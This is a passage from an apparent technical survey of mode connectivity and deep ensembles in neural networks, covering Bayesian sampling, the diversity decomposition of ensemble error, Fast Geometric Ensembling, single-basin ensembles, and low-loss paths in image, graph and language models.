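The four local methods are simple and weren't designed to move far from a solution, so Fort and colleagues also tested cyclic stochastic gradient MCMC. This method adds noise and repeatedly raises the learning rate to leave one solution, then lowers it to settle in another. They ran it on ResNet-18 from three random starts, for three cycles of 50 epochs each. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run were less diverse than networks from separate runs. The difference was statistically significant, although the cyclic method did well in absolute terms.

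In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) almost closed the gap with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs far more computation. It treats the weights as a particle sliding over the loss surface and computes every step from the full training set. A single sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of epochs, and they spread the work over 512 processors.

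*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tests whether one long sampling run, or chain, covers the same range of predictions as several chains from different starts. It compares the variance of predictions across all chains with the average variance within each. A ratio near 1 means that one chain varies about as much as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

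For some individual weights, by contrast, the ratio was very large. The chains stayed in different parts of weight space but covered nearly the same range of predictions, as we would expect if some of those parts contain the same networks with their units reordered. The test checks each prediction separately, so it could miss differences in which predictions occur together. It also used a sampler that behaves very differently from SGD. Still, it shows that a single chain can reach widely different functions without a new random start. The narrow range that Fort and colleagues found around each trained network is therefore partly due to their sampling methods.

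## Does diversity between modes explain why deep ensembles work?

Deep ensembles predict better than single networks, and in several benchmarks they beat approximate Bayesian methods, especially on data unlike the training set. The original argument for them came from the bootstrap, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data. But Fort and colleagues cite experiments in which different random initializations were enough and resampling could make an ensemble worse, so the success of deep ensembles needed another explanation.

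Averaging lowers the error, as a matter of arithmetic, when networks make different predictions. The explanation from mode diversity adds an empirical claim about the loss landscape, which is that separately trained networks make different predictions because they reach different function-space modes. Under this explanation, common Bayesian approximations sample around one mode and so average networks that nearly agree.

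### How disagreement lowers the error

Suppose $M$ networks predict a number. Let $f_m$ be the prediction of network $m$, $\bar f$ the average prediction and $y$ the target. Then

$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2}_{\text{mean error of the members}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

If two networks predict 1.2 and 0.6 and the target is 1, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10. Each prediction is 0.3 away from the average of 0.9, so the diversity is 0.09. The ensemble error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, lower than either network's error.

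Predictions of 1.2 and 1.8 have the same diversity, 0.09. But their mean error is 0.34, so the ensemble error is 0.25, and the network that predicts 1.2 would do better alone. Because diversity is never negative, an ensemble is never worse than its average member by this measure, but it can be worse than its best member. More diversity helps only if the mean error does not rise by as much as the diversity does.

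Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, define diversity as the mean loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction, a version that also covers the cross-entropy. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label, their cross-entropy losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511, so the diversity is 0.144. Disagreement about the wrong labels does not affect this diversity, because the cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label.

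Neither version applies to the error rate. With two classes, if one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.10, the average is 0.305, so the ensemble mislabels the image even though one of its two members labels it correctly.

The identity holds whatever makes the predictions differ. It therefore cannot show that the networks have to come from different modes.

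### The Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian prediction, although researchers often present the two as rivals. A Bayesian prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

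Here $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$, and the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of those weights given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so every method must estimate it from a limited number of weight settings.

Wilson and Izmailov point out that a weight setting adds little to the estimate if it computes nearly the same function as one already included. So with a fixed number of networks, it is better to choose good networks that compute different functions than to describe the posterior around one network in detail.

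They tested this on a small regression problem for which 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a nearly exact answer. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a variational approximation, which fits an independent bell curve to each weight. In the gaps between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty was about right, while the variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference.

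Their own method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian distribution around each of several separately trained networks and draws 20 networks from each distribution. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels. On highly corrupted images, it did significantly better than a plain ensemble with the same training time. On mildly corrupted images, its advantage was clearest with only a few separately trained networks. This fits what Jordahn and colleagues later found, that local sampling helps small ensembles but doesn't reliably help large ones.

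A deep ensemble only loosely approximates the Bayesian integral. The integral weights each function by its posterior probability, whereas a deep ensemble weights its members equally and includes functions according to how often training finds them. Wilson and Izmailov accept this because they want to estimate the prediction well rather than sample the posterior faithfully. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit Wild and others (2023) with a more rigorous link between deep ensembles and variational inference, the search for the closest match to the posterior within a chosen family of distributions.

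This argument supports averaging over different functions, but it does not show that those functions can come only from new random starts. In the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, a single chain covered nearly the same range of predictions as several chains from different starts, which is evidence that new starts are not the only source. Those runs needed far too much computation for ordinary use, so the practical question is whether a method that needs much less can also find useful diversity without separate training.

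### Fast Geometric Ensembling

Garipov and colleagues designed such a method in 2018, after finding that predictions change usefully a short way along a low-loss curve. Many low-loss paths pass through any trained network, they reasoned, so a network should be able to move a short distance and compute a different function without passing through high loss. Their method, Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), does not search for a curve and needs only one training run:

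1. Train a network in the usual way for about 80% of the normal time.
2. Continue training with a learning rate that moves up and down in short cycles of two to four epochs. In each cycle, it falls steadily from a high value to a low one and then rises again.
3. Save a copy of the weights whenever the learning rate reaches its lowest value.
4. Average the predictions of all the saved networks.

The high learning rate moves the network away from its last saved position, which lowers its accuracy somewhat, and the low learning rate restores the accuracy. For ResNet-164, Garipov and colleagues trained normally for 125 epochs, then varied the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.0005 in four-epoch cycles for another 22 epochs. This gave six networks within the usual training time of 150 epochs. For VGG-16 and Wide ResNet, they started the cycles from two different checkpoints of the same run and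 pooled the resulting networks, for totals of 22 and 12 respectively.

The table gives test error. One FGE run takes about as long to train as one ordinary network.

| Network | Dataset | One network | FGE, one run | Two separate networks | Three separate networks | FGE, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.75% | 6.48% | 5.89% | 5.90% | 5.66% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 4.72% | 4.54% | 4.10% | 3.77% | 3.98% |
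| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.65% | 3.40% | 3.31% | 3.52% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 25.7% | 25.28% | 24.45% | 23.54% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 21.5% | 20.2% | 19.04% | 18.59% | 18.21% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 19.2% | 17.7% | 17.48% | 17.01% | 16.88% |

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, FGE reduces the error from 21.5% to 20.2% with the same amount of training. This compares an ensemble of six networks with a single network, so it shows that FGE is useful but not that it can replace separate training. The results for three FGE runs cannot show that either, because they combine networks from three separate random starts. Even so, three separately trained networks beat three FGE runs for both residual networks on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-164, the error is 3.77% with separate networks and 3.98% with FGE.

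A better test is to compare one FGE run with two separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a single run gave 53% to 87% of the improvement from training a second network, in half the training time. On CIFAR-10, it gave only 29% to 40%. In all six cases, a single run therefore supplied some of the benefit of separate training but not all of it, even though it combined 6 to 22 networks rather than two.

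Disagreement between networks follows the same pattern. Two ResNet-164s from the same FGE run gave different labels to 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, while two separately trained networks disagreed on 19.97%. The individual FGE networks were also slightly less accurate than the separately trained ones, at 78.0% against 78.5%.

Moving farther through weight space did not produce a better ensemble. Snapshot Ensembles, an earlier method, uses cycles of 20 to 40 epochs from the start of training. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, its saved networks were about 40 apart in weight space, compared with about 7 for FGE. FGE still had lower error at every training budget, for all three architectures and on both datasets.

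FGE also stays in a region of low loss. When Garipov and colleagues joined each saved network to the next with a straight line, the training loss and test error stayed low along the line, and were even lower between the networks than at the networks themselves. They measured only successive pairs, so the saved networks may not all belong to one basin, but low-loss paths do connect them all.

On ImageNet, Garipov and colleagues started from an already trained ResNet-50 and ran FGE for five more epochs. Averaging the original network's predictions with those of three new networks lowered the error from 23.87% to 23.31%. They did not report an ensemble of separately trained networks for comparison.

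### Ensembles drawn from paths and volumes

Ensemble members can also come from a trained low-loss path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 evenly spaced networks from a one-bend chain between two ResNet-164s on CIFAR-100. The test error was 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of only the two end networks and 21.01% for an ensemble of three separately trained networks. The chain is defined by three sets of weights, as many as the three-network ensemble has, but it needs 50 predictions per image instead of three.

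Networks on the chain away from its two ends and its bend were overconfident. When Garipov and colleagues made these networks' predicted probabilities less extreme, the error fell to 20.7%, below that of the three separate networks. The chain still starts from two separate training runs, so it replaces only the third run.

Most of those 50 networks are probably redundant. In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) connected two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with a Bézier curve and added networks from the curve to the ensemble of the two ends. The network at the middle of the curve helped most, and adding more from other positions did not significantly improve the ensemble further. They also trained a small "bridge" network to predict the middle network's outputs from the internal features of the two ends. Its predictions explained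 92% of the variation in the middle network's probabilities, only slightly more than the 87% explained by the middle network of a different curve.

Benton and colleagues found a similar limit when they sampled from low-loss volumes. Ensembles drawn from volumes that connect several separately trained networks improved on the baselines only somewhat, and the best volumes tended to have the fewest corners. A likely reason is that a point drawn at random from a simplex mixes all its corners, so it resembles each trained network less as the number of corners grows.

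Benton and colleagues had more success with unconnected volumes, each built from one trained network. An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks had an error of about 6.2% on CIFAR-10. The researchers extended each network to a low-loss triangle by training two more corners, then sampled 25 networks from the three triangles. The ensemble of these 25 networks had an error of about 5.7%. For a given amount of training time, it was usually better to train fewer networks and extend each to a small volume.

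This result does not favour a single connected region over separate training, because the best ensembles used both. The gain from adding volumes also nearly vanished for an image transformer on CIFAR-100. The low-loss volume around that network was only about $10^{-21}$, and the networks in it were less diverse.

### Ensembles confined to one basin

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested the role of basins by building ensembles whose members had no barrier between them. They used five ResNet-20s per ensemble and gave every method the same total training.

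One method was to run the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues with five copies instead of two, splitting early in training. The other was to train one network fully, then continue at a constant learning rate and save four more checkpoints, each after another full training period.

To check that the members shared a basin, the researchers averaged the weights of all five in random proportions and compared the resulting network's accuracy with that of the members. Averaging separately trained networks lowered accuracy by 54 to 72 percentage points, while averaging the split copies changed it by less than one point. The table gives test accuracy.

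| Dataset | One network | Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | Ensemble of split copies | Ensemble of separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.00% | 94.17% | 94.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 74.95% | 75.92% | 78.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36% | 58.36% | 59.83% | 62.85% |

The split copies kept 82% of the ensemble's improvement over a single network on CIFAR-10, 53% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Networks in one basin can therefore provide a large part of the benefit, but separate training adds another two to three percentage points on the two harder datasets.

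That gap may reflect how training explores a basin rather than what the basin contains. One way to test this is to reorder the networks' neurons, which leaves their predictions unchanged. If reordering could move all five separately trained networks into one basin, that basin would contain an ensemble exactly as good as the original.

Lion and colleagues tried this with the weight matching of Ainsworth and colleagues and with their own extension, which matches all the networks to one another. On CIFAR-10, the extension reduced the drop in accuracy for averaged weights from 72 points to 15. The drop was still 41 points on CIFAR-100 and 45 on Tiny ImageNet. The reordered networks therefore did not share a basin at this width. Earlier experiments on matching suggest that better matching or wider networks might bring them closer.

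They came closer to a positive answer with distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. When the members of a single-basin ensemble learned from networks in other basins, the ensemble closed much of its gap to the separately trained one. So a basin can contain more diverse networks than ordinary training finds there. Lion and colleagues add that this diversity is hard to use without first training networks in other basins, so separate training is still needed in practice.

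### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

If diversity is what makes ensembles work, adding more of it might seem an obvious improvement. Fort and colleagues suggested looking for methods that are more diverse than deep ensembles, for example by explicitly pushing the members' predictions apart. Abe and colleagues tested this on 574 ensembles, with six architectures and four image datasets. They trained the members of each ensemble together and minimised

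$$L_{\text{mean}} + \gamma\, G$$

where $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the mean loss of the members and $G$ is a measure of their diversity. A negative $\gamma$ rewards diversity, a positive one penalises it, and zero gives ordinary ensemble training. They used four different measures for $G$.

The effect depended on network size. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8. For large networks, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, rewarding diversity made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on 29%. Penalising diversity hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty than without it.

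An ensemble of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet followed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with $\gamma = -0.5$ and 70.16% with $\gamma = -0.9$. In this experiment, $G$ was the gap between the mean loss of the members and the loss of the ensemble, so at $\gamma = -1$ the sum would equal the ensemble's loss. Training with $\gamma = -0.9$ was therefore close to training directly on the ensemble's loss, yet it made the ensemble less accurate on new images.

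Abe and colleagues attribute this to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large classifier's predictions. Suppose two networks both give the correct label a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.010. If one network's probability drops to 0.79, the diversity rises from 0 to 0.006, but the mean loss rises from 0.010 to 0.123 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.117. In the regression example, the errors of 1.2 and 0.6 partly cancelled because they lay on opposite sides of the target. Errors in the probability of the correct label can't cancel, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

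Two further results support this account. The images on which the reward increased diversity most were mainly ones an ordinary ensemble would have labelled correctly. Large networks trained on regression problems, where predictions can be too high or too low, did sometimes benefit from the reward.

Diversity can also come without a penalty on the members, for example from mixing architectures. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 four-network ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures usually did slightly better. But choosing stronger members helped far more, even though strong networks make very similar predictions.

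These results show that a more diverse ensemble is not always a better one. They do not affect the weaker claim that an ordinary ensemble beats its members because their predictions differ, which follows from the identity. They also do not contradict the diversity–accuracy plots of Fort and colleagues, in which separately trained networks stood out as both accurate and diverse.

Another objection is that ensembles may offer nothing that a better single network lacks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Abe et al. (2022), who questioned whether ensembles are necessary, since a single larger network can match their robustness and uncertainty estimates. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the advantage of ensembles shrinks when researchers first calibrate the networks so that their confidence matches their accuracy.

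Theoretical work cited by Abe and colleagues suggests that making an already large network larger reduces how much its predictions vary between training runs. An ensemble reduces the same variation by averaging, so the two methods may improve predictions for the same reason. If so, diversity still explains why averaging helps a given network, but enlarging the network is another way to get the improvement.

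Findings about BatchEnsemble also favour the diversity explanation. This method saves computation by giving all members the same weights, apart from a simple rescaling for each member. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Zamyatin and others found in 2026 that the members compute almost identical functions, and that the ensemble behaves much like a single network and is poor at recognising unfamiliar data. Having several sets of weights is therefore not enough if they all produce the same function.

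Separately trained networks differ most on unfamiliar images. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested methods that use a network's outputs or internal features to detect images unlike its training data. Five DenseNet-121s trained on ImageNet had nearly the same accuracy, between 74.25% and 74.46%. But with one detection method, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five networks that differed only in their random seeds. Combining the networks' outputs or features made detection better and more consistent.

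### Do high-loss barriers wall the members off?

Summaries of the diversity explanation often add a false claim about geometry. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, write that networks from different seeds converge to "distinct modes separated by high-loss barriers", and credit this explanation to Fort and colleagues. Fang and colleagues likewise describe separately trained networks as isolated modes.

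The barriers lie on the straight lines between networks, but Fort and colleagues themselves write that continuous low-loss paths connect any two optima, or "at least any pair empirically studied so far". Wilson and Izmailov also describe large connected regions of low loss that contain many different solutions and join separately trained networks.

The drawings accompanying the explanation may have contributed to the mistake. The cartoon by Fort and colleagues represents all the weights on a single axis, where the straight line is the only route between two points, so a barrier on it blocks every path.

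An ensemble can also benefit from diversity when no barrier separates its members. The earlier model $f(x_1, x_2) = p\,x_1 + q\,x_2$, trained on the input (1, 1) with target 1, has no barrier between the solutions $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Gradient descent reaches the first from (0.5, −0.5) and the second from (−0.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, −1), they predict 1 and −1. If the correct answer is 0, the mean error is 1, the diversity is 1 and the ensemble error is 0.

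The two-neuron network and its swapped copy are the opposite case, with a high barrier between them but no diversity. A barrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ensemble.

High-loss barriers can't explain why local Bayesian approximations fall short either, since FGE stays at low loss and still finds networks whose predictions often differ. Like the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results, this suggests that the local methods cover a narrow range at least partly because of how they sample.

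## How far do the findings reach beyond small image classifiers?

Most of the networks in the 2018 and 2019 path experiments classified small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The main exception was the recurrent language model that Garipov and colleagues trained on Penn Treebank. Their ImageNet experiment did not connect separate runs, because all its networks came from one ResNet-50. Since 2025, researchers have found low-loss paths for several other kinds of network, including small physics-informed ones, but often for only one or a few pairs of networks.

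### Moving a few layers at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, designed a search that walks from one network to another instead of bending a whole path at once. It repeats four steps:

1. Move the weights of some layers a small distance toward the target network.
2. Rescale those layers so that the variance of their weights returns to its starting value.
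3. Train the network until its loss falls below a threshold or it reaches a maximum number of steps.
4. Restore the variance again and save the network as the next point on the path.

If a layer's weights $W_j$ have mean $\bar W$ and variance $\sigma_W^2$, and the starting variance was $v$, the rescaling is

$$W_j' = \bar W + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\sigma_W^2}}\,\big(W_j - \bar W\big)$$

If the variance of each layer's weights were not kept fixed, the weights would shrink along the path. Halfway along the straight line between two layers whose weights are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the variance is 0.5. Because the mean weight is usually close to zero, keeping the variance fixed also keeps each layer at a nearly constant distance from the origin, so the layer moves approximately along the surface of a sphere instead of through its interior.

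Moving all the layers together toward the target network worked for a small MNIST classifier but failed for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues therefore start with the layers nearest the input and add later ones in stages. If the target network has smaller weights, for example because of stronger weight decay, they first shrink the starting network toward the origin, retraining it as they go.

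The method connected MobileNet, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet, RegNet and DLA, which are newer convolutional networks, and CCT, a small transformer for images. For ResNet-18, DLA and CCT on CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues repeated the search on at least ten pairs of each network, and the training loss stayed below 0.1. With more tuning and computation, they found a ResNet-18 path whose loss stayed below 0.006. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 paths, so low training loss did not guarantee low test loss, as was also true of some of the 2018 curves.

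The paper estimates that searching for a ResNet-18 path took the equivalent of 3,584 epochs of training even in the best case, compared with 30 epochs for each end network. The search was also run on ImageNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only once.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* used the same method on a small transformer trained on modular addition. Ten repetitions gave similar results, with accuracy above 99.85% along the path. Tian and colleagues suggest that all networks trained with SGD may lie in one connected region. But ten successful pairs, like the ten networks that Draxler and colleagues connected, cannot rule out that a minority of training runs end in a separate piece of the low-loss region.

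### Did the older methods fail?

Tian and colleagues argue that neither of the 2018 methods reliably connects independent networks. They ran AutoNEB four times with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the original code and settings. The saddle losses were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, whereas Draxler and colleagues had reported an average of 0.0324. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3, so none of the four paths had low loss.

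The reruns show that the released code can fail badly, but they don't explain why. Draxler and colleagues replaced their worst paths with detours, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Di Carlo and colleagues used AutoNEB on Wide ResNets and found paths with no rise in loss, so the method works in some settings. The comparison with the new method is also uneven, because AutoNEB had about 6.5 hours on ResNet-20, while the layer-wise search had 21 hours on the much wider ResNet-18, and greater width tends to lower barriers.

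The criticism of Garipov and colleagues is that their released training script uses the random seed 1 unless the user changes it, so running it twice produces two networks with the same starting weights. When Tian and colleagues ran it twice with VGG-16 using the default seed, the cosine similarity between matching layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. With different seeds, it was close to zero. When they tried to connect two networks with different seeds, the training loss on the curve exceeded 1.15.

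The released script cannot establish the claim that the published curves joined only closely related networks, because it uses PyTorch, and Garipov and colleagues ran their published curve experiments in TensorFlow, a different software library. Later work that used the script may still be affected. Anokhin and Yarotsky, for example, reran the original code, and their end networks may have shared starting weights if they left the seed unchanged.

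The evidence for one-bend paths comes from more than one script. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues connected separately trained VGG-16s to each other through a shared centre, and did the same with ResNet-34s. The highest loss on each path averaged 0.01 or less.

### Generating images and matching them to text

Yao and colleagues adapted the layer-wise search to two kinds of model that are not classifiers, and connected one pair of each. They used diffusion models trained on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, and NanoCLIP models trained on Flickr30k, a dataset of captioned photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. NanoCLIP learns to give a photograph and its caption similar internal representations.

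Extending the search to a diffusion model and NanoCLIP required changing the order in which layers move. In the diffusion model, skip connections link early layers to late ones, so the search starts with the outermost layers at both ends and works inward. In NanoCLIP, it alternates between the image and text parts. Replacing SGD with Adam in the retraining step mattered more than the exact order. With SGD, NanoCLIP's training loss could rise a hundredfold, while moving the layers in ordinary forward order raised the average loss by only 0.002 for either model.

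| Model | Highest training loss, layer-wise search | Highest training loss, AutoNEB |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, Flowers102 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| NanoCLIP, Flickr30k | 0.09 | 6.69 |

NanoCLIP's training accuracy never fell below 95% on the layer-wise path, but it dropped to 5% on the AutoNEB path.

The diffusion path looks much worse on new images. Its test loss peaks at 0.15, compared with about 0.04 at the end of the path and 0.18 at the worst point of AutoNEB's path. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks from the diffusion path and computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. This distance was generally higher between the ends of the path than at the ends, meaning the images were worse there, although the training loss hardly changed.

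Both paths also stop short of the target network. Several layers end at least ten times closer to it than they started but do not reach it, so strictly the paths do not connect the two networks. A final straight segment can complete the connection, but only if the loss stays low along it.

Yao and colleagues measured such a segment for the diffusion model. Its training loss reached 0.038, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the rest of the path. They present this small rise as a sign that the loss landscape around a trained network is not uniformly flat. If 0.038 counts as low loss, the extended path also reaches the target.

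They report no such test for NanoCLIP. They checked the straight segments between successive saved networks, where the maximum training loss rose by less than 5.3%, but those segments do not cover the final gap. The gap is probably harmless. If the loss rises with the square of the distance, as it does near a minimum, a gap a tenth as long as the original line would have about a hundredth of the barrier. Without a measurement, however, the NanoCLIP result establishes a low-loss path only to the neighbourhood of the second network.

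### Graph networks

A graph neural network predicts properties of the nodes in a graph, such as the topic of each paper in a citation graph, by combining information from linked nodes. In *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained graph convolutional networks on 12 graphs and repeated each experiment three times.

The barrier on the straight line depended heavily on the data. It was small on the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, but large on Squirrel and on Coauthor-CS, a graph of researchers linked by joint papers. In most cases, a quadratic Bézier curve avoided the barrier. Changing the type of graph neural network had little effect. Connectivity was better on graphs whose linked nodes tend to belong to the same class and whose classes are easier to separate.

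The graph researchers describe this pattern as different from that of fully connected and convolutional networks, where they take straight-line connectivity to be common. But straight lines between separately trained convolutional networks also cross high loss barriers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and curved paths avoid those too. The graph results therefore extend the 2018 findings. The researchers also suggest that the minima for the Squirrel dataset may lie in disjoint basins because its contour plot is rugged, but a two-dimensional slice cannot establish this.

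### Language models trained from scratch

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* reports the closest equivalent of the 2018 experiments for language models. It connects separately trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, each trained on roughly 983 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The method first aligns the two models using symmetries that leave their functions unchanged, then trains a chain with one bend between them. The table gives the average barrier in validation loss over five random seeds for models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with Muon, a newer optimizer.

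| Training text | AdamW, straight line | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight line | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A loss barrier of 0.06 raises perplexity by about 6%, and a barrier of 0.45 raises it by 57%. A similar chain connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The loss ranged from 3.48 to 3.55 at the reported points along the chain, although the two optimizers produce weight matrices with visibly different structure.

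*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies much larger models, but tests only straight lines between them. Li and Shen used published Pythia language models and measured the loss on WikiText. Their method applies function-preserving transformations, such as rotations of the internal representations, to both models and trains these transformations to lower the loss along the line.

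| Pythia model | Barrier, original weights | Barrier, weight matching | Barrier, trained transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The 160-million-weight model has a barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen call near zero but which corresponds to about 20% higher perplexity. The barrier remained low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen attribute the difference to factors other than scale, such as training data and initialization, but did not test which ones were responsible.

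They also conclude that large models are "not isolated endpoints in weight space". However, their lines join transformed copies of the models. For rotations this makes little difference, because a model's representations can be rotated gradually without changing the function it computes, which gives a low-loss path from the original to the rotated copy. Neurons and attention heads cannot be reordered gradually in this way, and both language-model methods use reordering, so neither experiment shows that a low-loss path joins the original weights of two large models.

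*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that, after matching, straight low-loss paths connect models that send each input through only some of their parts. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the low-loss region around a language model widens during training, but this finding does not concern paths between two models.

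### Barriers between different strategies

A barrier can come from neuron order alone, but in some experiments it coincides with a difference in what the networks have learned. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of their final layer.

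The convexity gap between two copies of the model is the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. Grouping the copies by this measure gave two clusters, the smaller with 12 copies. The clusters had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences, 84.4% and 83.9%.

The two clusters differed on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only compares words will predict that it does. On pairs of this kind, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%.

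The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On a duplicate-question recognition task, the clusters' F1 scores on the diagnostic set differed by only 0.012 (0.436 against 0.424). On a grammar task, one model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer training, showed no clear clusters.

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the clusters along which the loss on MNLI was nearly constant, but the loss on the HANS sentences peaked along the same paths. Differences in the order of neurons within attention heads did not explain the barriers, because matching showed that the neurons were already in the same order.

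In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to use different strategies. They added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct label, so a network could find the label from the box and ignore the picture. They trained some ResNet-18s with the boxes and others without. Quadratic curves connected the two kinds of network at low loss, but straight lines did not, even after neuron matching.

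They conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features of the input. To apply this, they fine-tuned networks on 2,500 images without boxes, using one loss term that rewarded a barrier on the straight line to the original network and another that encouraged the same internal representation of an image with and without the box. The table gives test accuracy for networks whose original training data had boxes on 60% of the images.

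| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, random picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The network's predictions still followed the box after ordinary fine-tuning, but followed the picture with the extra terms. Both terms mattered, so the barrier alone does not explain the improvement.

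The conjecture is hard to refute, since any remaining barrier could be due to imperfect matching. It also fits poorly with the evidence from separately trained networks of ordinary width, which often still have a barrier between them after matching, even though Jordan found no sign on ordinary test images that runs fall into groups with different strategies. A barrier is therefore a reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but cannot establish one. The converse of the conjecture is false, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, because a linear model can have a flat straight line between solutions that use different inputs.

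### Fine-tuned copies and frontier models

Many experiments on large models compare fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), for example, applied the curve search of Garipov and colleagues to pretrained language models. Such copies are usually much easier to connect than models trained in separate runs. Crisostomi attributes this partly to pretraining, which fixes the arrangement of the neurons before the copies diverge. Practitioners use this to average several fine-tuned copies into one stronger model.

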